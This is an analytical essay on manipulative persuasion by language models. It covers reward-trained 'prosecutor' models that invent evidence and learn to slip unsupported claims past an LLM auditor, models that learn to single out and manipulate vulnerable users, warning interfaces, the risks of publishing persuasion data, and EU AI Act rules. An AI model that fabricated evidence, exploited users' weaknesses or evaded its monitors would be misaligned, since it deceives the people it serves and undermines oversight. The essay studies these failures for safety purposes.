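Coercion often lies in the wording. For example, a prosecutor can delete "I urge you to update your belief" and keep the rest of the argument. But if the argument depends on an invented confession, deleting the confession weakens the case. To avoid inventing one, the model also has to check its claims against the evidence.

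The penalty may also have been too lenient on fabrication. It depends on how many different misaligned strategies appear in a game, not how often each appears, so a prosecutor loses 0.3 whether it invents one witness or six. Four of the six misaligned strategies that the models used most are coercive, and a prosecutor that used all four would lose 1.2, more than the juror's belief could add to its reward. The auditor already counts fabricated claims separately, so researchers could test this explanation by penalizing each one.

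Another possibility is that the model couldn't avoid fabrications it didn't recognise. Wei and colleagues tested this by training the prosecutor to tell real evidence from false claims while still rewarding it for the belief shift. The false claims averaged about 10 words and the real evidence about 33, so a model could have learned to call anything short false. To prevent this, they added false examples made by changing one detail in real evidence, and true examples made by paraphrasing it.

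The model became almost perfect at recognising fabrications, yet it used about as many misaligned strategies as before. Recognising a false claim doesn't help if making it still earns a reward. The penalty reduced misaligned strategies but didn't make the model much better at recognising fabrications. Wei and colleagues report no model trained with both, although a model that recognises false claims and loses reward for making them would be the fairest test of this explanation.

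### Penalising false beliefs instead of tactics

A penalty doesn't have to depend on strategy labels. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, penalised a model for leaving its listener with false beliefs. Their measure, belief misalignment, is:

misalignment = (listener's distance from the truth afterwards − distance beforehand) / number of speaker's turns

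In the house-selling task, which Wei and colleagues later reused, the seller knows five facts about a house. Suppose the house has no garage and the buyer initially thinks there is a 50% chance it has one, so her distance from the truth is 0.5. If the seller convinces her that a garage is 90% likely, the distance grows to 0.9 and misalignment rises. If he admits there is no garage and her estimate falls to 10%, the distance shrinks to 0.1. If he avoids the subject and her estimate stays at 50%, misalignment doesn't change, so he gets no penalty for withholding the fact.

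Twenty people rated how deceptive 60 conversations were. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with belief misalignment, which is based on what the listener ends up believing, and 0.61 with the number of false statements the speaker made. This supports measuring the listener's beliefs, since a few false claims about something important can mislead more than many false claims about trivia.

The next table shows results for the house-selling task, with both measures on a scale from 0 to 1. The reinforcement learning method, PPO, makes well-rewarded replies more likely, much as the prosecutors' training did.

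| Seller | Success at the task | Belief misalignment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B before assistant training | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after assistant training | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuned on filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Trained only to maximise success | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Trained with PPO to minimise misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

Abdulhai and colleagues emphasise the fall from 0.49 to 0.11, a 77.6% reduction, and say it came without a significant sacrifice in performance. But success also fell, from 0.53 to 0.40. That is a loss of about a quarter, which would matter to a company selling houses.

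Honesty may not have caused that loss, because the model trained only to maximise success, with a different method, also scored 0.40. The training may have made these models worse sellers. Fine-tuning on filtered conversations, presumably those with less deception, cut misalignment to 0.25 without reducing success. Clean demonstrations worked better here than for Wei and colleagues' prosecutors, perhaps because they were not followed by training that rewarded only outcomes.

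Asking for honesty was less reliable. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model told to be truthful had a misalignment score of 0.75, up from 0.67 by default. The same kind of instruction seemed to help Gemma 2, a Google model, whose score fell from 0.48 to 0.33.

A penalty on false beliefs catches some deception that a taxonomy would miss, such as true statements that together create a false impression. But it requires a list of the relevant facts, which is easy to write for a house with five features and much harder for career advice. It also doesn't cover manipulation that leaves people with accurate beliefs. If the food bank volunteer uses true statements about hunger to make her neighbour feel guilty, he has learned nothing false. A developer who wants to prevent guilt-tripping or threats therefore still needs labels for them.

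### Would it work on people?

The prosecutors learned to persuade another language model, but different things persuade people. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models' judgements of which arguments are persuasive with records of whether people had changed their minds. Every model's judgements matched the human outcomes only slightly. The models gave more weight than people did to signs of credibility and to arguments that stayed close to the topic, and less to novelty and emotion.

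Training against such a juror would reward a prosecutor more for inventing forensic experts than for exploiting fear or grief. The experiment may therefore overstate how much fabrication would increase with human listeners and understate how much emotional manipulation would. It is also poorly suited to detecting emotional manipulation because the taxonomy counts guilt and fear as aligned.

Cheng and You had 45 participants review 149 conversations to check their simulated listener. The results suggested that its opinions shifted in reasonable directions and by reasonable amounts. But a reader can find a reaction reasonable without sharing it, so this test is easier to pass than a comparison with people's own reactions. The choice of listener also mattered a great deal. A single message from DeepSeek-R1 gained an average of 0.23 points with a Llama model and 1.48 with a Mistral model.

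Other research, including Bozdag, Acikgoz and colleagues' 2026 paper *Learning to Persuade Exposes How Easily LLMs Abandon Correct Beliefs*, suggests that some models are too easily persuaded. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), which concerns models as legal decision-makers, cites earlier findings that larger models and those trained to reason are harder to persuade. A stronger model acting as juror might have dismissed video from a Victorian pub. It might also have led the prosecutor to tell more plausible lies, just as the stubborn juror led it to fabricate more than the neutral one did.

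The prosecutor models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters. A more capable model could build a better honest case and have less need to lie, or it could invent evidence that is harder to recognize as false. Wei and colleagues mention a test in which Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model from 2026, used misaligned strategies to get better prices from suppliers, so the problem isn't confined to small models. But they leave open whether reward training changes large models as much as small ones.

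### When the auditor becomes the target

In the courtroom experiment, the same model played the juror, audited the tactics, determined the penalty and chose which demonstrations were clean. A prosecutor can raise its reward by using fewer misaligned strategies or by using them in ways the auditor doesn't recognise, and their recorded rate falls either way.

This is possible because the auditor's instructions define only specific, checkable inventions as fabrications. A model that loses reward for inventing a witness could instead write that the defendant "had the manner of a man repeating a rehearsed story". The evidence doesn't support that claim either, but the auditor would probably classify it as a characterisation and let it pass. The rule keeps an ordinary audit conservative, but a model trained against it could learn which unsupported claims go unpenalised.

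*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) provides evidence that this kind of oversight can fail. Models rewarded for approval from simulated users reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. Using language models as judges to filter out problematic outputs during training helped in some settings and backfired in others, sometimes producing subtler manipulation.

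There is some evidence that the prosecutors' improvement was real. Human reviewers mostly agreed with the auditor's verdicts in a sample that included models trained with the penalty. But those models had trained for 100 steps, while the main results come from models trained for 200 steps, which had longer to learn what the auditor misses. Wei and colleagues also replaced the juror with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and found a similar balance between persuasion and misaligned strategies. This makes it less likely that the prosecutors had learned tricks that only worked on one juror, but the original auditor could still have been missing the same tactics.

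A developer can test for evasion with a second auditor that plays no part in the training. Suppose both auditors find fabrication in 60% of conversations before training with the penalty. Afterward, the original auditor finds it in 10% and the second in 45%. Most of the apparent improvement would be evasion. If both found it in about 10%, the developer could have more confidence in the result, but people would still need to check some of the unflagged conversations because two language models may share the same weaknesses. The second auditor must also stay out of later training, because the model can learn to evade it too once its verdicts affect the reward.

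## Does telling people which tactic is being used protect them?

Penalties in training reduce manipulative tactics without eliminating them, so some will still reach customers. An auditor that spots one could warn the person reading it. Two experiments from 2026 suggest that warnings can greatly reduce a chatbot's influence if they reveal its goal. A notice that the chatbot is an AI has almost no effect. It is less clear whether naming the tactic adds further protection, because the experiment that showed people a model's tactics during the conversation also revealed its hidden goal.

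### Four things a chatbot could disclose

Suppose the shop's chatbot writes to Ines, "Only two left, so I'd order today." The shop could put any of four notices beside that message.

| What the notice discloses | What Ines would see |
| --- | --- |
| The speaker is an AI | "You are chatting with an AI." |
| It wants to persuade her | "This assistant has instructions to get you to order today." |
| Whose goal it serves | "It works for the shop, which wants to clear this model before a new one arrives." |
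| Which tactic it is using now | "This message uses scarcity, which can make people decide faster than they otherwise would." |

Of the four notices, only the one about the tactic has to change from one message to the next, so only it needs strategy labels. None of them would show Ines whether the shop really has just two laptops, and the stock count would help her more than the word "scarcity".

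### Why a warning might work

Friestad and Wright's persuasion knowledge model (1994), a theory from consumer research, holds that people respond differently to a message once they recognise it as a tactic. Ines might first read "only two left" as news about stock. If she recognises it as an attempt to hurry her, she may give the claim less weight or decide that the laptop is still a good buy. The model predicts that people who recognise a tactic will scrutinise the message more closely, but won't automatically refuse.

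People often miss tactics when nobody points them out. Even when Sabour and colleagues gave their agent a list of tactics, only 28.9% of participants in the financial scenarios and fewer than 10% in the emotional ones mentioned signs of an ulterior motive.

Researchers have studied two ways of preparing people to resist persuasion. Forewarning means telling them that someone is about to try to persuade them. Inoculation, which William McGuire proposed in 1961, exposes them to a weakened version of an argument so that they can practise resisting it. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) cites a meta-analysis by Banas and Rains, which found that the resistance extended to arguments the inoculation hadn't covered.

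However, people can recognise a tactic and still misjudge the claim it is used to support. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on interfaces that defend people against manipulative chatbots, describes five studies with 7,286 people. Inoculation against emotional manipulation made participants better at identifying it, but they got better at telling true claims from false ones only when they were also prompted to think about accuracy. Most of this research used fixed posts and articles, so the findings may not apply to a chatbot that mixes useful advice with pressure.

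### Saying that it is an AI

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues had 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The AI label changed this by 0.11 points compared with no label, with a margin of error of about two points either way.

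*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested a similar label in live conversation. 1,500 UK participants talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The chatbot was given the information prompt that had worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues. Support rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no notice and by 13.1 points among those who saw a card about the AI before the conversation and a banner throughout it.

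Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that the label failed because participants already knew they had talked to a chatbot, as at least 98% did in every group. That can't be the whole explanation, because only 31% of Gallegos and colleagues' unlabelled readers thought an AI had written the message. The label was therefore new information for many readers in that study, but it still made no difference. Gallegos and colleagues also suggest that people find logical, factual messages credible whoever wrote them.

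Other studies have found a penalty for AI authorship. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people rated arguments as less persuasive when the label named an AI instead of a human. These ratings don't show whether the label affected how much people changed their minds.

Identity may matter more when a bot makes personal appeals. In *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built a bot from the PersuasionForGood conversations and had it ask 790 people to donate part of a $2 payment. Each person was randomly assigned to see the name "Jessie" or "Jessie (bot)" beside every message. The label barely affected what people believed, as 36.1% of those who saw "Jessie (bot)" thought they had talked to a human, compared with 34.3% of those who saw "Jessie".

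People who thought Jessie was human were more likely to donate, especially if the bot had asked personal questions such as "Do you have kids?" When the team looked only at participants who believed the displayed name, the odds of donating were about 40% lower with the bot label. This comparison is no longer randomized, because it compares people who thought Jessie was human with people who thought it was a bot. Someone who found the conversation warm may have been more inclined both to give and to think Jessie was human.

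### Saying what it wants

The remaining third of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants saw a longer card with the AI label and the words "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion". The card also named the position the chatbot would argue for, described the chatbot's method as presenting facts and expert opinions, and quoted its instruction to conceal its aim.

Support rose by 6.3 points in this group, about half as much as in the other two, and the estimated effect was in the same direction for all 60 policies. Participants thought of more counterarguments and found the conversation more manipulative, but they were not significantly angrier and didn't leave sooner.

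Everyone in the experiment knew that the chatbot came from a campaign promoting the policy, so participants who saw no card could have guessed its aim. Stating the aim on the card still made a large difference. The instruction to conceal the aim may have been especially damaging, since it is evidence of bad faith, but the experiment can't separate the effects of the card's parts.

It is also unclear how much of the reduction counts as protection. The chatbot presented evidence, which most taxonomies class as rational persuasion, and a person who ignores sound evidence because of its source is no better off. Some scepticism was reasonable, because Hackenburg and colleagues found that this prompt made models' claims less accurate. A better test of protection would measure whether people discounted the false claims more than the true ones.

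### Naming the tactic as it happens

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether showing people a model's tactics protects them. In the experiment, 488 people in the US asked Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a Google model, for advice on a subject they were unsure about. The model had a hidden, harmful goal, such as steering someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. Before each reply, it chose at most one of the 17 manipulative tactics in Shen and colleagues' PUPPET taxonomy.

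About half of the participants saw an ordinary chat window. For the others, an interface called DISARM turned the model's private choices into warnings.

1. After the third reply, a notice warned that the chatbot could be manipulative, named the kind of pressure in the latest reply and marked earlier replies that had used a tactic. A short tutorial followed.
2. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply named the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social.
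3. Participants who clicked on a reply saw the relevant phrase highlighted, the name of the tactic, an explanation of how it might work on them and the hidden goal it might serve.
4. A summary, which participants could open at any time, counted the manipulative replies and listed the tactics and hidden goals.

People without the warnings moved 15.3 points towards the harmful belief on a 100-point scale, while people with them moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. The effect (d = 0.50) was larger than the 0.35 the team had expected from earlier research on forewarning and inoculation.

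This is good evidence that the whole package protects people, but weaker evidence that the strategy labels do. The package also revealed the hidden goal, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr halved a chatbot's influence without labelling any of its messages. After the tutorial, people using DISARM saw a tactic's exact name only if they clicked on a reply or opened the summary, until DISARM showed everyone the full summary at the end of the conversation. To find out what the label adds, researchers would need to compare four groups: people who see no warning, only the goal, only the tactic, or both.

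Two other factors may have enlarged the effect. The chatbot had instructions to back off when someone resisted, so part of the reduction may have come from its gentler behavior. Participants who had just learned that the chatbot was manipulative may also have chosen their final rating to show that they weren't fooled. Their intention to act on the advice fell by less than their trust in the chatbot's intentions.

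The warnings seldom led to confrontation. Smith and colleagues classified 1,927 messages from people who used DISARM. In 40.5% of the messages, the person simply continued the conversation, and in 4.6% they challenged the chatbot's motives. People who mostly went along with the chatbot tended to change their beliefs more, though they may have been easier to persuade in the first place.

A general warning about a tactic worked less well in a larger experiment. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that 2,610 people discussed a real dilemma in their lives with a sycophantic chatbot, one that flatters people and agrees with them too readily. Some saw a permanent banner disclosing the sycophancy. The banner slightly lowered their trust in the chatbot, but didn't change how understood they felt or how much the chatbot influenced them.

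One possible reason is that the banner, unlike DISARM, never pointed to a particular sentence. Another is that the chatbot was agreeing with people about their own lives. People may find it easier to resist a stranger's policy argument than to give up the belief that they were right in a quarrel.

### When the label is wrong

DISARM took its labels from the manipulative model's plan. A company that wants to deceive its customers won't supply that plan, so an independent warning system would have to work from the conversation alone. Smith and colleagues tried this and gave up. Two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, with a kappa between 0.35 and 0.49. A language model's labels agreed with theirs only slightly more often than expected by chance, with a kappa between 0.01 and 0.11.

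If the shop really has only two laptops left, a mistaken warning about false scarcity could persuade Ines to wait and miss out. The auditor in the earlier shop example would be wrong in nearly three quarters of its warnings about false scarcity.

Flagging only some tactics can also mislead people. *I Won the Election!* (2021), a study of warnings on Twitter, describes an "implied truth" effect, in which people find false posts credible when those posts carry no warning. If the auditor flags some of the chatbot's messages but misses its lie about the stock, Ines may assume the lie has passed a check.

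Everyone in Smith and colleagues' experiment talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the results can't show how DISARM would affect people who are getting good advice. Researchers could test this by adding a realistic number of false warnings to conversations with an honest chatbot. If people rejected its advice too, much of DISARM's apparent protection might come from general distrust.

### When people stop noticing

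Even accurate warnings can become tiresome. Smith and colleagues interviewed 12 people who had tried an early version of DISARM. The participants rarely used a permanent panel listing every tactic and described it as overwhelming. They preferred short tags, with details on request. The final version therefore interrupts people only once.

People may also remember seeing warnings without remembering what the warnings were about. In *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024), about 90% of participants who were shown warning labels on news headlines noticed them, but on average they correctly recalled only 60% of the headlines that had carried one. Timing also matters. *AI Watchdog* cites brain-imaging research in which people often disregarded warnings that interrupted a task, but disregarded the same warnings much less often when they came at a quieter moment.

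Each of the chatbot experiments measured a single conversation. Someone who sees the same scarcity tag every week may stop reading it.

### When disclosure helps the speaker

Admitting an interest can make an adviser seem candid. Smith and colleagues cite research on human advisers in which disclosure led people to give biased advice too much weight, or to feel more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. The chatbot's influence fell in both chatbot experiments that disclosed a hidden aim, so any such effects were outweighed. Perhaps people feel less awkward rejecting a machine's advice than a person's.

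A warning system could still give false reassurance. Smith and colleagues worry about a "protective honeypot", an interface whose warnings make a manipulative chatbot seem safe, so people keep talking to it. In some cases the best advice would be to end the conversation. The disclosure itself may also be false. For example, a shop could describe its sales assistant as an impartial adviser. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

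Some tactics work even on people who know about them. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) asked people to complete a hypothetical form about their medical care if they became too ill to decide. One option was preselected to nudge people towards it. The team told some participants about this before they chose, and told others afterwards and let them revise their answers. The preselected option still influenced their choices, and accepting a default saves effort even when people know why it is there.

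A tactic that still works on people who have been told about it isn't necessarily fair, so developers can't allow it on that basis alone. Good evidence ought to keep working after disclosure, and part of the effect of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's factual chatbot did persist. But defaults and flattery can also keep working.

A developer could also train a model to persuade people despite the warnings. If listeners saw tactic labels during training and the developer rewarded the model only for the outcome, it would learn whichever tactics still worked, including any the labels missed. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr never told their chatbot which notice a participant had seen, so it could not adapt to the notice. Their results may therefore overstate how well a disclosure would work against a model that had learned to expect it.

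### Warnings now or records later

A warning during the conversation can reach Ines before she pays, but the system has only seconds to produce it. A reviewer who reads the record afterwards can consider the whole conversation, check the stock level and correct a mistaken label. If Ines learns the next day that the shop had forty laptops, she can still return hers, provided the shop accepts returns. A later review is less useful when the decision is harder to undo, such as resigning from a job or ending a friendship.

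Smith and colleagues' experiment provides some evidence that revealing a chatbot's hidden goal after a conversation doesn't fully make up for a lack of warnings during it. After the main questions, the researchers told everyone about the goal. People who had used the ordinary chat window then thought less of the chatbot's advice, but they still rated it more favourably than people who had seen warnings. The researchers didn't ask about the original belief again, so we don't know whether learning the truth afterwards reversed the change in that belief.

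Researchers sometimes have good reason to delay telling participants which tactics a chatbot uses. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) revealed a chatbot's conversational strategies in stages during interviews after the conversations, because revealing them earlier could have changed how participants behaved and what they remembered thinking.

Regulators can also make better use of imperfect labels than customers can. A regulator with thousands of records can estimate the auditor's error rates and correct the overall figure for them, or look for patterns such as guilt-tripping whenever someone tries to cancel. Ines sees only one warning about one laptop and cannot tell whether it is a false alarm.

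## Should labelled data and trained models be published, and what do the rules forbid?

To measure how often chatbots guilt-trip customers, a regulator needs a detector, which requires labelled examples. Researchers can supply those examples by publishing their data, but scammers can download it too.

The case for publishing is stronger for most strategy labels, because a manipulator can already get something similar. It is weaker for labels of people's weaknesses, records of which messages changed minds, and models trained to persuade. European law leaves most of these decisions to researchers, because its ban on manipulation applies to AI systems on the market or in use, not to datasets.

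### What would a manipulator gain?

The relevant quantity is marginal risk, the harm that publication adds to what would have happened anyway:

marginal risk = expected harm if published − expected harm if withheld

The marginal risk of publishing a dataset depends on the scammer's next-best option as well as on the dataset. In an invented example, a scammer writes to 100,000 people. He defrauds 200 of them with a small open-weight model, 260 with the same model fine-tuned on the published dataset, and 300 with a frontier model. Publishing the dataset adds no victims if he can use the frontier model, but it adds 60 if the company that runs that model blocks him.

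Publishing a list of tactics probably adds very little risk. Papers already print their taxonomies with definitions and examples, and Sabour and colleagues found no clear extra effect when they gave such a list to a model that already had a hidden goal.

Labelled conversations may help manipulators more, but manipulators can make their own. Open-weight models have already relabelled PersuasionForGood, and GPT-4 wrote the conversations used to train PersuGPT. Homemade labels would contain errors, as the published ones do.

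Models also use persuasive techniques without being trained on strategy labels. In *I understand your perspective*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) gave three older models posts from ChangeMyView and told them only that they had one chance to change the poster's view. Nearly every reply expressed trust in the poster, often with a phrase like the one in the paper's title. Human replies that had actually changed a poster's mind seldom did this. Crowdworkers then compared 100 of those human replies with replies by GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. In 83% of cases, they judged the model's reply more likely to succeed. This is weak evidence of persuasion because the crowdworkers were guessing what would change someone else's mind, but the study does suggest that withholding labels wouldn't keep a model from sounding sympathetic.

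A finished model saves a manipulator more work than a dataset because he doesn't need to know how to train one. No company can close his account, and the researchers can't recall the model once others have copied it. Open models are also widely used. They accounted for about a third of usage in late 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, according to data cited in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

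Small open models may gain the most from extra training. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, choosing replies by their predicted effect helped Llama far more than it helped models that companies had already trained extensively. That method relied on conversations labelled with how far each listener's opinion had moved, not with the strategies the speaker used. Labels of opinion change may be more useful to a manipulator than strategy labels.

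### Detectors need examples

The best argument for publishing is that dialogues labelled for manipulation can train detectors that other data can't. *MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024; not the PersuasionForGood team) contains 4,000 labelled dialogues from film scripts. Three annotators read each dialogue and decided whether it contained manipulation, which of 11 techniques the speaker used and which of five weaknesses in the victim the speaker exploited.

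Without fine-tuning, Llama 2 13B called 879 of 899 harmless dialogues manipulative. Its overall accuracy in the main test was 69.6%, about what it would have scored by answering "manipulative" every time. Fine-tuning it on seven related datasets, on subjects such as hate speech and stress, barely helped. The best of them raised accuracy to 72.7%, while fine-tuning on MentalManip itself raised it to 76.8%. GPT-4 Turbo, a much stronger model, reached 72.4% with three examples in its prompt.

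The trained detector still wasn't good enough to use alone. Its published scores imply that it wrongly flagged nearly two in five harmless dialogues. These models are also old, and film arguments have little in common with chats about laptops. Current models may need the training data less, but researchers would still need labelled examples to test whether they do.

Other researchers also need the data to check published claims. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* reports that tactics explain very little about who donates, a finding that depended on the PersuasionForGood team releasing its conversations. When a company audits its own chatbot with private data, outside researchers can't check the results.

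Research on persuasion can also protect models. In the Shanghai report, Liu and colleagues describe training that reduced shifts in models' opinions by up to 62.36% without harming their general abilities. Such training could help an agent shopping on Ines's behalf resist a pushy seller, but it wouldn't protect Ines if she shopped for herself.

### Labels that describe the victim

Some labels describe the listener rather than the speaker. In MentalManip, these labels cover five weaknesses: naivety, dependency, low self-esteem, taking on too much responsibility and over-intellectualising. About 730 of its dialogues carry at least one of them. The labels could help train a detector to flag a chatbot that exploits a user's dependency, or train a small model to exploit it.

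A capable model may not need to be taught this. In the PersuSafety tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet exploited a simulated listener's vulnerabilities without extra training. A scammer would probably benefit most from information about the person he is writing to, which film dialogue does not contain.

General findings about personality are an intermediate case. Jaipersaud and colleagues used their probes to compare listeners' personalities with persuaders' strategies. In both of their datasets, persuaders used more emotional appeals with more extroverted listeners, and the researchers suggest that extroverts may be more susceptible to such appeals. They acknowledge that this could help someone target particular psychological profiles, but advise caution about the result because models disagree considerably when estimating extroversion from text. The result might therefore be of no use to a scammer.

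### What researchers have done

Researchers who name these risks often publish anyway. The most striking case is DeepDebater, which Roush, Gonier and colleagues (2025) built to compete in American school and college debates. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* describes how its teams of AI agents plan a case, search more than three million pieces of evidence, and write the speeches and rebuttals.

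| Work | Misuse that the researchers name | What they published |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues, *MentalManip* | Chatbots that manipulate people, for instance in scams | Dataset and code |
| Dönmez and Falenska | Models trained to persuade particular groups for harmful purposes | Data and code |
| Roush and colleagues | Personalised manipulation, fake public opinion, fraud, harassment and pressure on vulnerable people | All code, with transcripts, audio and video |
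| Jaipersaud and colleagues | Persuasion aimed at particular personality types | No persuasive model or new persuasion dataset |

None of the four ethics statements sets conditions on who may use the material. The MentalManip statement says that addressing the risk of misuse is crucial but doesn't propose how to do it. Dönmez and Falenska advise against harmful uses and call for work on detecting manipulative models. Such a warning may influence other researchers but won't deter scammers.

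Roush and colleagues write that they didn't aim to make "a turnkey persuasion system". They also describe DeepDebater as easy to run and encourage every reader to try it. A full debate cost $1 to $3 in August 2025, or $3 to $5 with spoken audio, which a fraudster could easily afford.

Releasing DeepDebater probably adds less risk than its title suggests. It won 17 of 20 simulated debates against human-written cases, but a language model judged them, and the five human experts who rated parts of its arguments were debate coaches rather than ordinary listeners. The release adds a tested workflow that uses prompts and an existing OpenAI model, with no training on persuasion. OpenAI could cut off someone who misused the published version, although a determined user could try replacing the model with an open one.

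Jaipersaud and colleagues call the risks of their work minimal, partly because they release no persuasive model. That distinction is reasonable, but a detector can also be dual-use. They trained one of their probes to estimate whether the listener is being persuaded. Someone could use such a probe to score several possible replies and send the highest-scoring one, much as Hackenburg and colleagues' system did with predicted belief shift. A developer could also use a manipulation detector to train a model to avoid detection.

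Releasing only a detector would help a scammer less than releasing a persuasive model. Gated access, in which applicants say who they are and what they want the files for, would suit labels of vulnerability and records of belief change. However, a student without a well-known university behind her may wait months or get no reply, and applicants can lie. A licence that forbids manipulation is easier to arrange. Scammers will ignore it, but a legitimate company's lawyers probably won't, and the licence gives a hosting site grounds to remove copies.

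### The ban in Article 5

The European Union has the most directly relevant law. Article 5 of its AI Act bans certain practices outright, and Radel-Cormann, writing for the European Audiovisual Observatory, dates the start of the ban to 2 February 2025. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a guide by Germany's network regulator, gives four conditions for the ban on harmful manipulation, all of which must hold:

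1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The objective or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour.
4. This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The wording reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu is even narrower. It covers only systems that appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and so lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made.

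The European Commission originally proposed to ban only subliminal techniques, which work below the level of awareness. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, amendments by the European Parliament added manipulative and deceptive techniques. Without this addition, the ban would hardly apply to chatbots, since customers are aware of the messages they read, such as "Only two left."

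The same analysis concludes that the ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate. This matters for models rewarded only for outcomes. Wei and colleagues' prosecutors learned to invent evidence although their prompt told them to be honest, and a shop's sales agent could learn to lie in the same way. The article covers effects as well as objectives, but it also describes the techniques as "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive, so a shop might argue that it had no such purpose.

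A related ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, again only where significant harm results or is likely. Low self-esteem and naivety, two of the vulnerabilities labelled in MentalManip, are not listed, so a regulator would usually have to rely on the general ban on manipulation in those cases.

The European Commission's non-binding *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (February 2025) have separate sections on the techniques, the distortion of behaviour and the significant harm. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, came into force in July 2026 and adds two prohibitions to Article 5. These take effect on 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). They concern intimate images and child sexual abuse material, so the rules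 on persuasion do not change.

### Transparency and the most capable models

Article 50 covers disclosure and has applied since 2 August 2026. Chatbot providers must make sure people know they are dealing with AI. Lexology's *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations* notes an exception where this is obvious from the context. Providers must also put machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Systems that were on the market before 2 August have until 2 December 2026 to add the marks, according to the legal briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

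These duties only require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI, which protected almost nobody in the experiments on disclosure. Article 50 doesn't require a company to reveal its chatbot's goal or tactics, although revealing the goal worked far better.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary and is aimed at the companies that make the underlying models. Its safety chapter, published in July 2025, applies to the most capable models and lists harmful manipulation among the risks companies should assess. The main concern is influence over large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. Akbulut and colleagues observe that the code and Article 5 both define manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes, whereas their tests also cover process harm.

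### What AI companies forbid

The three leading American developers treat manipulation differently. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework as a dangerous capability to test for. The threshold concerns models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. Akbulut and colleagues expanded on the tests that Google reported for Gemini 3 Pro, and published their protocols and test materials so that other developers can run similar experiments on their own models.

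In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks that its Preparedness Framework tracks and left it to its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Google, by contrast, assesses how much a model could do in the wrong hands.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, comes closest to the process-based definition of manipulation. Claude may appeal to someone's emotions or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, and it must not exploit psychological weaknesses. Claude can breach these rules even without causing significant harm. The constitution separates Claude's own attempts to influence people from requests for help with persuasion, so writing a one-sided essay for a user isn't automatically a breach.

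These policies apply to each company's own models and services. They don't stop anyone from fine-tuning an open-weight model from another developer on MentalManip.

### A charity bot and a sales agent

Suppose a charity trains a bot on emotional appeals, and a shop trains its sales agent on examples of false scarcity. Both operate in the EU.

| Rule | Charity bot | Sales agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
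| Article 5 | Whether its stories mislead or its appeals impair donors' judgement, and whether donors suffer significant harm | Whether hurried customers suffer significant harm |
| Article 50 | Whether donors know it is an AI | Whether customers know it is an AI |
| Code of practice | Whether the maker of an underlying frontier model assessed manipulation | The same |
| Anthropic's constitution, if the bot runs on Claude | Whether its appeals are accurate and relevant | Whether its claims about stock are true |

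The charity bot is probably lawful if it tells true stories and asks for fifty pence, because an emotional appeal isn't manipulative in itself and a small donation does nobody significant harm. It could be unlawful if it invented a dying child and kept pressing a pensioner until she had given away her savings. Both versions might have learned from the same labelled conversations.

The sales agent's deceptive technique is easy to establish because the shop chose it, but significant harm is harder to show. Ines might overpay by £50 for a laptop that works, which seems well short of significant harm. An agent that used the same line to sell ruinous loans would be much closer to the ban. Article 5 also covers significant harm to a group, so a regulator could argue that thousands of small losses add up, though the shop would surely dispute that.

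Ordinary consumer law fits Ines's case better. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005) treats a false statement about a product's availability as misleading if it is likely to lead an average consumer to buy something they otherwise wouldn't. The directive doesn't require significant harm, and it applies whether a person or a machine wrote the statement.

### Labels as evidence

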